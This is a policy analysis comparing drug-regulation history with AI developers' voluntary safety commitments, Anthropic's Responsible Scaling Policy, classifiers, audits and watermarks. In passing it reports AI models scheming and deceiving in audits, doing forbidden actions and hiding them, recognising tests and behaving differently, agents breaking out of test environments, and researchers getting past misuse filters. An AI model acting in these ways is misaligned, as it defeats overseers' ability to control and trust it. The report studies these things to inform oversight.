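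Something similar happens when funders check compliance. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, can withhold grants from researchers who don't report. According to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, a 2022 audit found that NIH had not made sure the trials it funded complied, and NIH has since sent grantees more than 300 letters. Companies applying to sell a drug also have to certify that they have met the registry's requirements, which gives them a reason to get their records in order before they apply.

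Requiring a study after a drug goes on sale is most awkward when the result might take the drug off the market, because the company has little reason to hurry. Since 1992, FDA has given some drugs for serious illnesses accelerated approval based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour. The company must then confirm that patients really benefit, but it is already selling the drug. In December 2022, Congress allowed FDA to insist that the confirming trial be under way before approval, and gave it a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug if the trial fails or the company neglects it. FDA can therefore make the company start the trial while it still needs approval, but the result still arrives after the drug is on sale.

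An AI developer that promised to finish its safety testing after release would resemble a drug company with accelerated approval, except that no regulator could withdraw the product. The developer might well do the tests, but it would be under much more pressure to explain away a bad result than before release, because customers would already depend on the model.

### A reward for studying children

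Companies used to test many drugs only in adults, so physicians had to guess the right dose for a child. Since 1997, American law has let a company get six more months free of generic competition if it carries out the studies in children that FDA asks for. Since 2003, FDA has also been able to require such studies for many new drugs.

Unusually, the company earns the reward for doing the studies properly, whether or not the drug works in children. Because a bad result doesn't forfeit the reward, the company has one less reason to avoid the studies. The results also go to FDA, which can change the drug's label, so someone other than the company acts on them.

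The reward is poorly targeted because its value depends on sales, which may have little to do with children's needs. Suppose a study costs $20 million. For a drug that earns $1 billion a year, six more months of protection are worth up to $500 million, so the company does the study. For a drug that earns $10 million a year, they are worth up to $5 million, so the company doesn't, even if far more children take that drug. If an old drug has no protection left to extend, its maker gets no reward for studying it.

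The legal requirement doesn't depend on sales, but it mostly covers illnesses that adults and children share. FDA can also let a company postpone the studies until after the agency approves the drug for adults, so they are again due after the drug goes on sale instead of being a condition of selling it. A single study can sometimes satisfy the requirement and earn the reward, which makes it hard to tell whether the requirement or the reward persuaded the company to do it.

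A reward of this kind could persuade an AI developer to run a check that it would otherwise skip, but it wouldn't make the developer hold the model back. The result would have to reach somebody who could make the developer do that.

### Studies that ran and results that nobody acted on

Antidepressant companies reported bad trial results more fully to FDA, which could block a sale, than to medical journals, which could not. Erick Turner and colleagues, in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), compared the trials that companies had submitted to FDA with the versions in journals. Nearly all the trials that FDA considered positive had been published. Most of the others had either never been published or had been published in a form that made them look positive. Physicians relied on the journals, so they got a much rosier picture of the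 drugs than FDA did.

This is close to a direct comparison between required and voluntary disclosure, because the companies, the drugs and the trials were the same. It suggests that a developer might report bad safety test results fully to a regulator while telling customers and other researchers very little.

Companies have withheld evidence of harm as well as evidence that a drug didn't work. Sim and Detmer report that in 2004 GlaxoSmithKline paid $2.5 million to settle a lawsuit over the suppression of results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children. That is a small sum for a company of that size, and it would hardly have influenced a manager's decision about whether to publish.

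The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, is a harder case. FDA approved it in 1999. A large trial published the next year found more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. This was possible, because the trial had no placebo group, but it was also the explanation that let Merck keep selling the drug. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after a trial against a placebo also showed a higher risk. Sim and Detmer mention that critics accused Merck and Pfizer, which sold related painkillers, of withholding results about heart risks.

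The first four steps of adoption went fairly well. Merck knew how to run a trial, ran it and got a warning. It failed when it had to act on the warning, and the ambiguity of the result made that failure easier to defend. Early warnings about an AI model will usually be at least as ambiguous. When an audit suggests that a model has a hidden aim, staff can nearly always find an innocent explanation, such as a badly worded test, and sometimes they will be right.

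### The power to refuse

Across these cases, requiring proof before sale seems to have changed companies' conduct more than requiring them to report results afterwards. Expense can't explain the difference, since a large trial costs vastly more than posting its results. Companies pay for the trial because they can't sell a new drug without it, but many sponsors don't post the results.

Companies complete most of the studies that come after approval, which complicates this. It suggests that the timing of a duty matters less than whether an authority knows who must do what and has something the company will want later. AI has only a few leading developers, so an authority could track them far more easily than FDA can track thousands of trial sponsors.

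The FDA's influence depends on its power to refuse approval, whereas a leading AI developer still mostly decides for itself when a model is ready. Voluntary safety testing in AI is therefore more like effectiveness research before 1962, or the posting of results when no law requires it, than like modern drug approval. A figure such as 26% from diabetes trials shouldn't be used as the chance that a developer adopts a particular test, but it is a good reason not to assume 100% adoption without saying so.

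A drug company and the FDA can also agree in advance what a trial will measure, such as deaths or blood pressure, and what result would count as success, but there is no agreed measure of hidden misalignment. Some AI models can recognise a test and might then behave differently, which a drug can't do. A regulator that had to approve models without a trustworthy measure might block safe ones, or might approve any model submitted with enough paperwork.

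The FDA has also had decades to settle what counts as good evidence, often in court. An AI regulator would start with very few precedents. Developers also replace models much faster than drug companies replace drugs, so a review that took as long as DESI would cover models that nobody had used for twenty years.

The lack of agreed tests for AI may be less of an obstacle than it seems. According to an FDA history, the 1938 law did not specify which tests a company had to run. It let officials block a drug or ask for more data, and they later negotiated many of the requirements with companies and physicians. They had an easier start than an AI regulator would, though, because a simple animal test would have shown that Elixir Sulfanilamide was poisonous.

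## Have AI developers kept their voluntary safety commitments?

As far as outsiders can tell, AI developers have kept many of their promises to test models and publish information about them, but the leading companies have weakened their promises to stop. Unlike a drug company that defies the FDA, a developer that changes a voluntary commitment usually risks little more than bad publicity.

### Public evidence for half of what companies promised

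In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The signatories promised to red-team their models, share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws, and protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated content, report their models' abilities and limits, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

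Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that the sixteen companies had kept the eight commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. For each indicator, they searched each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024, partly with an AI search tool. A company scored one point if they found a document showing that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise.

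The average score was 52%. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the search ended. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged about 54%.

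The method's main weakness is that it treats a lack of public disclosure as failure, though only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company scores zero if it guards its model weights well but doesn't say how, and it has a good reason not to, because a detailed description might help a thief. Some signatories also train few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect. The 17% score for weight security is therefore probably the study's least reliable measure of what companies actually do.

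Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may be keeping promises without publishing evidence of it. They argue that public evidence is still a fair standard for public promises, and that each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish.

The scores could also be too generous. A document can show that a security programme exists without showing that it works, or that the company has it because of the commitment. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report on their actions about six months after making a commitment, partly to make clear whether the commitment changed anything.

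None of the 30 indicators concerns delaying or withholding a model. A company could score 100% by testing its models and publishing the results, even if it then released every model that failed. The 52% therefore doesn't measure whether companies act on bad results. It is also a poor estimate of the chance that a company keeps its word, because it measures how much of their promised work companies had publicly documented by the end of 2024.

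### Lower grades and weaker pledges

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses evidence up to June 2026 and relies more on judgement. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and safety frameworks. They had press reports, the companies' publications and survey answers from five of the companies. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator.

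Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind came next, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got higher than a D+ for its preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns, and that Mistral objects that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights. Reviewers who worried less about catastrophe might well have given higher grades on the same evidence. The institute also admits that it can't verify what companies tell it, or easily distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure.

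The index's most important finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. This finding depends much less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new versions of a company's framework. Anthropic also openly explains its change.

These four companies wrote four of the five safety frameworks that the institute found. The fifth, from xAI, has no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a release decision. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had not published a framework.

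Two of those four, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI), were among the sixteen companies that pledged at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a framework before the next summit, in February 2025. By June 2026 they were sixteen months late with a document that a small team could write without delaying any product. Competition can't explain much of that delay, so some companies probably never took the pledge very seriously.

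### What Anthropic expected its policy to achieve

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is the best-documented test of whether if-then commitments work. Its first version, from September 2023, set out packages of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. If tests showed that a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to apply the stricter ASL-3 package. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original pledge to temporarily stop training more powerful models if Anthropic couldn't keep up with the necessary safeguards. Anthropic described ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels mostly blank, to fill in later.

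When Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, it described how it had expected the original to reduce risk (Anthropic, 2026). Staff would build safeguards faster because launching a model would depend on them. Rivals would adopt similar policies, which might become industry standards or laws. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would apply the safeguards itself and use its test results to persuade other companies and governments to act. It had doubted that it could provide the strongest safeguards, such as protection against hackers working for a government, on its own, but had hoped that governments would see the danger and help by the time these were needed.

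Much of this theory of change relied on people outside Anthropic, who might not respond even if the company kept its promise.

Anthropic's policy partly worked. To meet ASL-3, the company built classifiers, which check users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. It began applying the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic to work on this one, believes the company's models would be much easier to misuse for chemical and biological weapons without something like the policy. The classifiers needed work from many departments with other priorities, and a written requirement gave them a shared reason to cooperate. Karnofsky is unsure, though, whether this goal deserved so much of the company's effort.

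OpenAI and Google DeepMind also followed with broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and legislators in California, New York and the EU later drew on the same ideas. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes one way this happens. Recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, which soon become more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but Amodei is describing the success of his own strategy. The effect should also be strongest for practices that recruits notice and rivals can easily adopt, and a filter or a published framework is much easier to copy than a long pause.

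Anthropic mostly followed its own rules, but in October 2024 it admitted to a few lapses. It had finished one set of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. The company judged the risk minimal, which seems fair for the three-day delay. It then extended the interval to six months so that staff wouldn't have to rush. The change may well produce better tests, but it also shows that a company that writes its own rules can respond to a missed deadline by extending it.

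In May 2025, the month it first applied its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic narrowed the security requirements so that they no longer covered attacks by sophisticated insiders. The company called this a minor revision. The change is harder to judge because it may have been a sensible correction to an overly strict standard, but it also made ASL-3 easier to meet just as it took effect.

### Why the thresholds didn't persuade anyone

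Anthropic was most disappointed that its tests rarely gave clear results. Its newer models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

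On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating research, but said that ruling this out was also becoming increasingly difficult and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

Anthropic says it applied the safeguards when it was unsure, but the ambiguity left it with a weak case for asking anyone else to do the same. This was a failure of measurement as well as of political will, and clearer tests might have made the rest of the theory of change more likely to work. Researchers who develop such tests can reasonably cite this as evidence that their work matters, as long as they don't assume that governments would have responded to a clear result.

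Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The higher safety levels were getting closer and seemed likely to require protection against the most capable government hackers. The research organisation RAND considered that standard "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought that would defeat the purpose of the policy.

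### The pause that never came due

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause even if its rivals don't. Version 3.0 of the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report. Anthropic doesn't treat the goals as hard commitments, but it will publicly grade its progress on them. Outside experts must review the risk reports in certain circumstances.

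Some readers took the new version to mean that Anthropic would no longer pause at all. In April, Anthropic added a clarification that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Any company is free to pause, so the clarification is not a commitment that outsiders can hold Anthropic to.

The original commitment lasted 29 months. Anthropic says it never reached a point where the policy required a pause, and it changed the policy before reaching the higher levels. A tally of broken promises would therefore not include this one. But if a researcher had started a three-year project in 2023 to develop a test, expecting Anthropic to pause if a model failed it, the commitment would have ended before the test was ready. For estimating adoption, whether a company has broken its promises matters less than whether those promises are likely to last until they become hard to keep.

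Anthropic has a good record so far on the softer goals that replaced the pause. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers both released and unreleased models. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal that the company reached in October, nearly three months early. The goal was an automated method that finds ways past Anthropic's biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence that it could do this. But the company judged its own success, and the goal didn't require it to give up any sales.

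Anthropic has since made a more expensive choice that its policy didn't require. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company delayed its latest model by six weeks because its misuse filters were not good enough, and also limited employees' use of the model. Amodei said the delay could last longer if progress was unsatisfactory by January. In September, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had temporarily paused some work over safety concerns.

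These decisions are evidence against the view that a company will act on a bad result only if it has committed to do so in advance. But they were easier than the pause that Anthropic gave up. Its staff know how to improve a filter and can guess how long it will take. They could do neither for a model with hidden aims. Six weeks is a real sacrifice in this industry, but Karnofsky thought that meeting the higher safety levels might have required a pause of years.

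### Was it ever a promise?

Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, published a defence of the new policy on the day it came out. The marriage gives Karnofsky a financial interest in the company, but the defence contains substantial concessions and is worth taking seriously.

In Karnofsky's account, the main goals of these policies were to make companies work harder on safeguards, to try out practices that might become law, and to build agreement about the risks. He says a long voluntary pause was never one of them. METR's first description of the idea in 2023 included an escape clause for a company whose less careful rivals were rushing ahead. Karnofsky wishes the original policy hadn't given such a strong impression that Anthropic would stop on its own.

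He also thinks a pause by Anthropic alone could easily backfire. Several companies are close behind the leaders, and he expects at least some of them would treat the pause as an opportunity instead of a warning. Anthropic would look alarmist, and its rivals might find it easier to raise money and hire people. He can imagine circumstances in which pausing alone would be right, but doesn't think anyone can describe them well enough in advance to make a good commitment.

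Another argument is that the new policy makes it easier for staff to be honest about test results. Under the old policy, the company might have had to stop for years if staff concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, so everyone involved had a reason to conclude that it hadn't. Under the new policy, the same conclusion leads to a paragraph in a risk report. Karnofsky reports that the old requirements were already harming the company's risk assessments.

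If this is right, promising to act on a bad result can make a company less likely to find one, even when its model is dangerous. The new policy may help Anthropic run its checks properly, which is the third step of adoption, but it does so by dropping the commitment to the fourth step, acting on the results. Having an outside evaluator decide whether a model has crossed the threshold would reduce the problem while keeping the commitment to act, although the company would still need to accept the evaluator's decision. Anthropic has moved a little in that direction. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, has been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports and has had to approve the reviewers.

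Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit that serves the AI safety community, objected that Anthropic's staff had described the policy very differently. He wrote that they had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold Anthropic to it. By his account, they had said that Anthropic might revise the policy as it learned more, but never that the commitment depended on other companies making the same one. Habryka argued that if it did depend on that, the policy could have stated this plainly.

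Karnofsky's own statements were consistent enough that Habryka had no complaint about them. Karnofsky's 2024 explanation of if-then commitments mentions escape clauses, and the version of Anthropic's policy in force before February 2026 had one. But removing the commitment goes much further than invoking an escape clause, which applies only in the situation it describes and requires the company to admit publicly that it is using it. Critics in the same discussion added that a company hasn't really committed to pausing if it can rewrite the commitment whenever its leaders think a pause would be a mistake.

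Karnofsky doubted that many people had made important plans because of the pledge, and asked for examples. Habryka thinks the harm was larger and less direct. In 2023 he had wanted people concerned about AI to press governments for direct limits on development. By his rough estimate, 60% of the field's talent and money instead went into plans that combined tests of dangerous capabilities with commitments to act on the results. An employee of METR disputed part of this, saying that METR had hired very few people away from full-time technical safety work. Karnofsky answered that governments had shown even less interest in an immediate slowdown than in conditional rules, so Habryka's preferred strategy might have achieved no more.

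Neither of them can show what would have happened otherwise, but they hardly disagree about what companies will do. Karnofsky thinks companies weren't planning to take the most demanding steps alone, either before or after the revision. He helped design these policies, so his view is strong evidence against counting on a unilateral pause. It also means that some researchers had probably relied on a promise that he didn't expect any company to keep if that required a great sacrifice.

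### Promises that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI has kept its safety framework, but since April 2025 it has reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It says it would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute counted this change among OpenAI's rollbacks of its commitments.

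There is a reasonable case for such a clause. If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm than before but are just as much of a burden on the company. Companies may also be more likely to keep a conditional promise than an absolute one that could ruin them. And if each company knows that its rivals will relax their safeguards when it does, it gains less by relaxing its own.

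A single careless developer can release all the others from their promises. Suppose five developers build similarly dangerous models in the same year, and each has an independent 90% chance of using proper safeguards. The chance that all five do, so none triggers the clause, is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The odds could be worse, since four of the nine companies in the index have no published framework. OpenAI's conditions limit how far it would lower its safeguards, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

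Companies have also made their support for a wider pause conditional. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The institute observes that in every case this support depends on several leading companies, including ones in the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. No company offered to go first, and none defined what should trigger or end the pause. These statements may help governments negotiate an agreement, but they don't yet commit any company to pausing.

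In July 2023 OpenAI also made an unusually specific research promise: over the next four years, it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led a new team to do this work. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Later that month Fortune reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

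OpenAI never published figures that would show whether it kept the promise, and the four years don't end until July 2027. The company could in principle have given the computing power to other alignment researchers. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023 and excluded whatever it acquired later. If a company's computing power triples every year, 20% of its original supply equals less than 1% of its supply three years later. So even if OpenAI kept the promise exactly, alignment's share of its resources could have fallen sharply. Greenblatt's argument that plans to have AI do the alignment research could work without a change of priorities assumes that this share stays constant.

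This promise was not among the eight that Wang and colleagues examined, so it did not affect OpenAI's 83% score. Such scores cover only the commitments that researchers chose to check, and companies have made many others.

### The 2026 accord

The White House turned to voluntary commitments again in 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke out of several companies' test environments. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a four-point accord. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and enough authority for the staff who oversee them. They also agreed to outside audits and to reviews by an independent committee of each company's board. President Trump called the accord "morally binding",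 but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but administration officials agreed on some with the six companies at a meeting on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The wording for the board committee is weaker. The companies "will aim to" have it meet by the same date to review compliance, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

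As of 6 December 2026, none of these deadlines had passed, so nobody can say yet whether the companies will meet them. The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in some of the ways Wang and colleagues recommended. It sets dates, and it covers a small group of companies with more similar businesses, although Nvidia mainly sells chips. Outsiders should be able to tell whether a company has hired an auditor and published a plan, but the internal standards and the board's review will be harder to judge unless the companies publish those too.

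It also covers fewer developers. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed in 2023, are not among the six, nor are Mistral or any of the Chinese developers in the index.

The first deadlines should be easy to meet. Anthropic, for example, had already given METR and other outside evaluators access to its models similar to that of its employees, so it may need to do little more than formalise that arrangement. If all six companies have auditors by January, they will have shown that they can keep an easy promise for three months. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the dated steps requires a company to delay a model if an auditor finds a problem, so each company still decides whether to do so.

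## Which safety techniques have developers put to use, and have they acted on the results?

Developers have put several safety techniques into their products. Most of the techniques that spread improved a product or made it possible to sell. In 2026, some developers also delayed or restricted models after a bad result. The delays lasted weeks or a few months, and the companies usually had a fair idea of what they needed to fix.

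### Human ratings

The most widely used safety technique is probably reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and picked the better one. A second model learned to predict their choices, and the system learned to act in ways that earned high scores from that model. After about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot could do a backflip, a movement that is hard to specify in a formula.

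Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's language models. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. For a model of GPT-3's size, the extra training used less than 2% as much computing power as the original training. The extra training also lowered scores on some standard benchmarks, a loss the researchers called an alignment tax, but they greatly reduced it by mixing in some of the original training text. OpenAI made these models the default for its business customers in January 2022 and used a similar method for ChatGPT that November.

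A company that cared nothing about safety would also have adopted human feedback, because it improves the product. The history of human feedback therefore shows that developers quickly adopt safety techniques that improve the product, but it is little evidence of how they treat techniques that don't.

### Classifiers that became cheaper

Anthropic's classifiers against weapons misuse are a better test, because most customers get nothing from them. Anthropic pays for the extra computing power, and the classifiers sometimes block customers' harmless requests.

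*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that the first version of the classifiers added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model and refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 conversations sampled from Anthropic's chatbot.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that these drawbacks had limited the system's practicality. They first replaced the separate checks on requests and answers with a single classifier that reads each answer together with the request, which was harder to fool but used 50% more compute. They then had a small classifier read everything and pass only the tenth it flagged as suspicious to a better one. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut compute by a factor of 5.4. Finally, they built a first check that needs very little extra compute because it reuses the main model's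 own calculations.

The finished system used less than a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. If the first version's 23.7% overhead is a fair starting point, the overhead is now about 1% (23.7% × 1.5 ÷ 40), but this estimate is rough because the two papers tested different models.

Anthropic began using classifiers in its products in May 2025, between the two papers, so it was already incurring the overhead and had a direct reason to reduce it. Judging the technique's prospects by the first paper's 24% overhead would have been too pessimistic. A technique's overhead at publication may be a poor guide to its later overhead, at least when a company with many engineers wants to keep using it.

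The number of refusals also depends on what the classifiers have to block. Few customers ask about pathogens, but many ask about software flaws, and the same question can come from an attacker or from someone fixing their own program. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this safety margin was much larger than in any earlier launch, and the company had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before. It also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic concedes that this "carries real costs for us with customers" and that many users found the safeguards too broad.

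Fable 5's classifiers annoyed customers but let Anthropic sell the model to everyone. The company offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted partners.

### Audits and training in ethics

Anthropic now runs alignment audits as part of preparing a model. In February 2026 it held a 24-hour internal review of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview before letting staff use it widely, the first time it had held such a review. The review was meant to make sure the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. The model passed, and staff began using it on 24 February.

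In its system card, the long report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by essentially every available measure. It also reports that its models had, on rare occasions, done things they were clearly not allowed to do and, even more rarely, had seemed to hide them. The company rates the risk from misalignment as very low, but higher than for its previous models, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves.

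Anthropic has changed a model in response to an audit at least once. In 2025 the outside evaluator Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, found that it often schemed and deceived, and advised against releasing that version even inside the company. Anthropic reported in the Claude Opus 4 system card that it had largely fixed the problem in the version released that May. This is how Bowman's plan for repeated audits should work, although the warning came during training, when Anthropic could correct the model without withdrawing anything from customers.

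Techniques that change how a model learns, such as alignment pretraining, fit more easily into a developer's routine. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training them directly on cases like those in the test also improved their scores, but not their results in separate audits. The experiments don't show how much of the advice-based method Anthropic uses in its current products.

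### One watermark deployed and one held back

Two companies built much the same text watermark but made different decisions about it, which allows an unusually close comparison, even though watermarking isn't an alignment technique. A text watermark slightly changes which words a model tends to choose. Readers don't notice the change, but software with the right key can detect the pattern in a long enough passage.

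The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had debated for two years whether to release a tool for watermarking ChatGPT's text, and that the tool had been ready for about a year. According to internal documents, it was 99.9% accurate when there was enough text. But in a survey of ChatGPT users, nearly 30% said they would use the product less if it had a watermark and a rival's didn't. OpenAI then confirmed that it had the method and gave other reasons for hesitating, including that people could get round it by having another model rewrite the text, and that it might stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language.

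Google added its own watermark, SynthID, to its Gemini chatbot. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) compared ratings for about 20 million Gemini answers with and without the watermark and found no meaningful difference. Rewriting the text weakens Google's watermark too, so this weakness can't explain why only one of the companies went ahead. In its safety index, the Future of Life Institute has since credited Google DeepMind with strong watermark protection.

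The watermark had almost no technical drawbacks in either case. OpenAI risked losing customers who didn't want anyone to recognise their text as AI-generated, such as students, and ChatGPT probably had more of them. The survey question was about a watermark that a rival didn't have, so a rule that covered every company would remove much of the worry about losing customers.

The European Union's AI Act contains such a rule. As adopted in 2024, it requires companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect, starting in August 2026. The European Commission later proposed more time for systems already on the market. Anthropic now has a text watermark as well and has published an explanation of how it works. Its adoption of a watermark fits the view that the law changed companies' calculations, but Anthropic may have had other reasons.

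### What the adopted techniques have in common

| Technique | Cost to the developer | Commercial benefit | Fit with existing training | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | Under 2% extra training computation in 2022, plus paid raters | Large, since the model becomes more useful | An extra stage after the main training | OpenAI and DeepMind |
| Weapons classifiers | About 24% extra computation at first, perhaps 1% later, plus refusals | The company can sell a stronger model widely | Little change, since they mostly run beside the model | Anthropic |
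| Alignment audits | Staff time, and retraining after a bad result | Small, mainly reassurance for cautious buyers | Separate from training until they find a fault | Developers and outside evaluators |
| Training on ethical reasoning | New training material | Some, if the model behaves more reliably | Very close | Anthropic |
| Text watermark | Little computation, but a possible loss of users | Little or none for a chatbot | No retraining | Google and OpenAI separately |

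Companies' decisions about whether to use these techniques fit the effect on sales better than the running cost, which predicts use rather poorly. Anthropic used the classifiers although they were expensive at first, and OpenAI held back the watermark although it cost almost nothing.

Nearly all of these techniques also came from the companies that use them. Employees can adapt a method to the company's models and try it on real traffic, which outsiders usually can't do. Outsiders contributed mostly by finding faults, as Apollo did. But companies have more reason to write about their own inventions than about ideas they took from elsewhere, so the table may understate how many techniques came from outside.

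Rejected techniques pose a similar problem, because a developer that adopts a safety technique can publish a paper about it, while one that tries a technique and drops it normally publishes nothing. The public learned about OpenAI's unused watermark because somebody told a newspaper. Suppose outsiders hear about 90% of the techniques that companies adopt but only 10% of those they reject. If five adoptions and one rejection are publicly known, the apparent adoption rate is 83%, but the true numbers would be about six adoptions and ten rejections, a rate of about 36%. Nobody knows the real percentages, so a list of published cases is not a reliable guide to the adoption rate.

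### Mythos, restricted twice for different reasons

The public is more likely to learn of a safety decision when it restricts a model that people are waiting for. In early 2026, Anthropic's tests showed that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. That April, the company decided not to make the model generally available and instead gave access to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. According to the system card, the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction.

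Anthropic's own check therefore caused the restriction, and the company gave up sales it could have made. The partners' access brought it goodwill and some business, so the net loss is unclear. The evidence was also unusually hard to dispute, since a working attack on a browser has few innocent explanations. The restriction also had a natural end about two months later, on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with the new classifiers and kept Mythos 5 for its partners. Anthropic still uses this arrangement, offering Fable to all users and letting organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

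Three days after the June launch, Anthropic withdrew both models for a different reason. The US Commerce Department had used export controls to bar it from giving any foreign national access, including its own employees who weren't American citizens (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic couldn't quickly check its customers' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone that evening.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic thought this far too minor to justify a recall. It repeated the work with other models, and all of them could write the same exploit, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. This is Anthropic's account, and the government gave no details of its concern in its letter.

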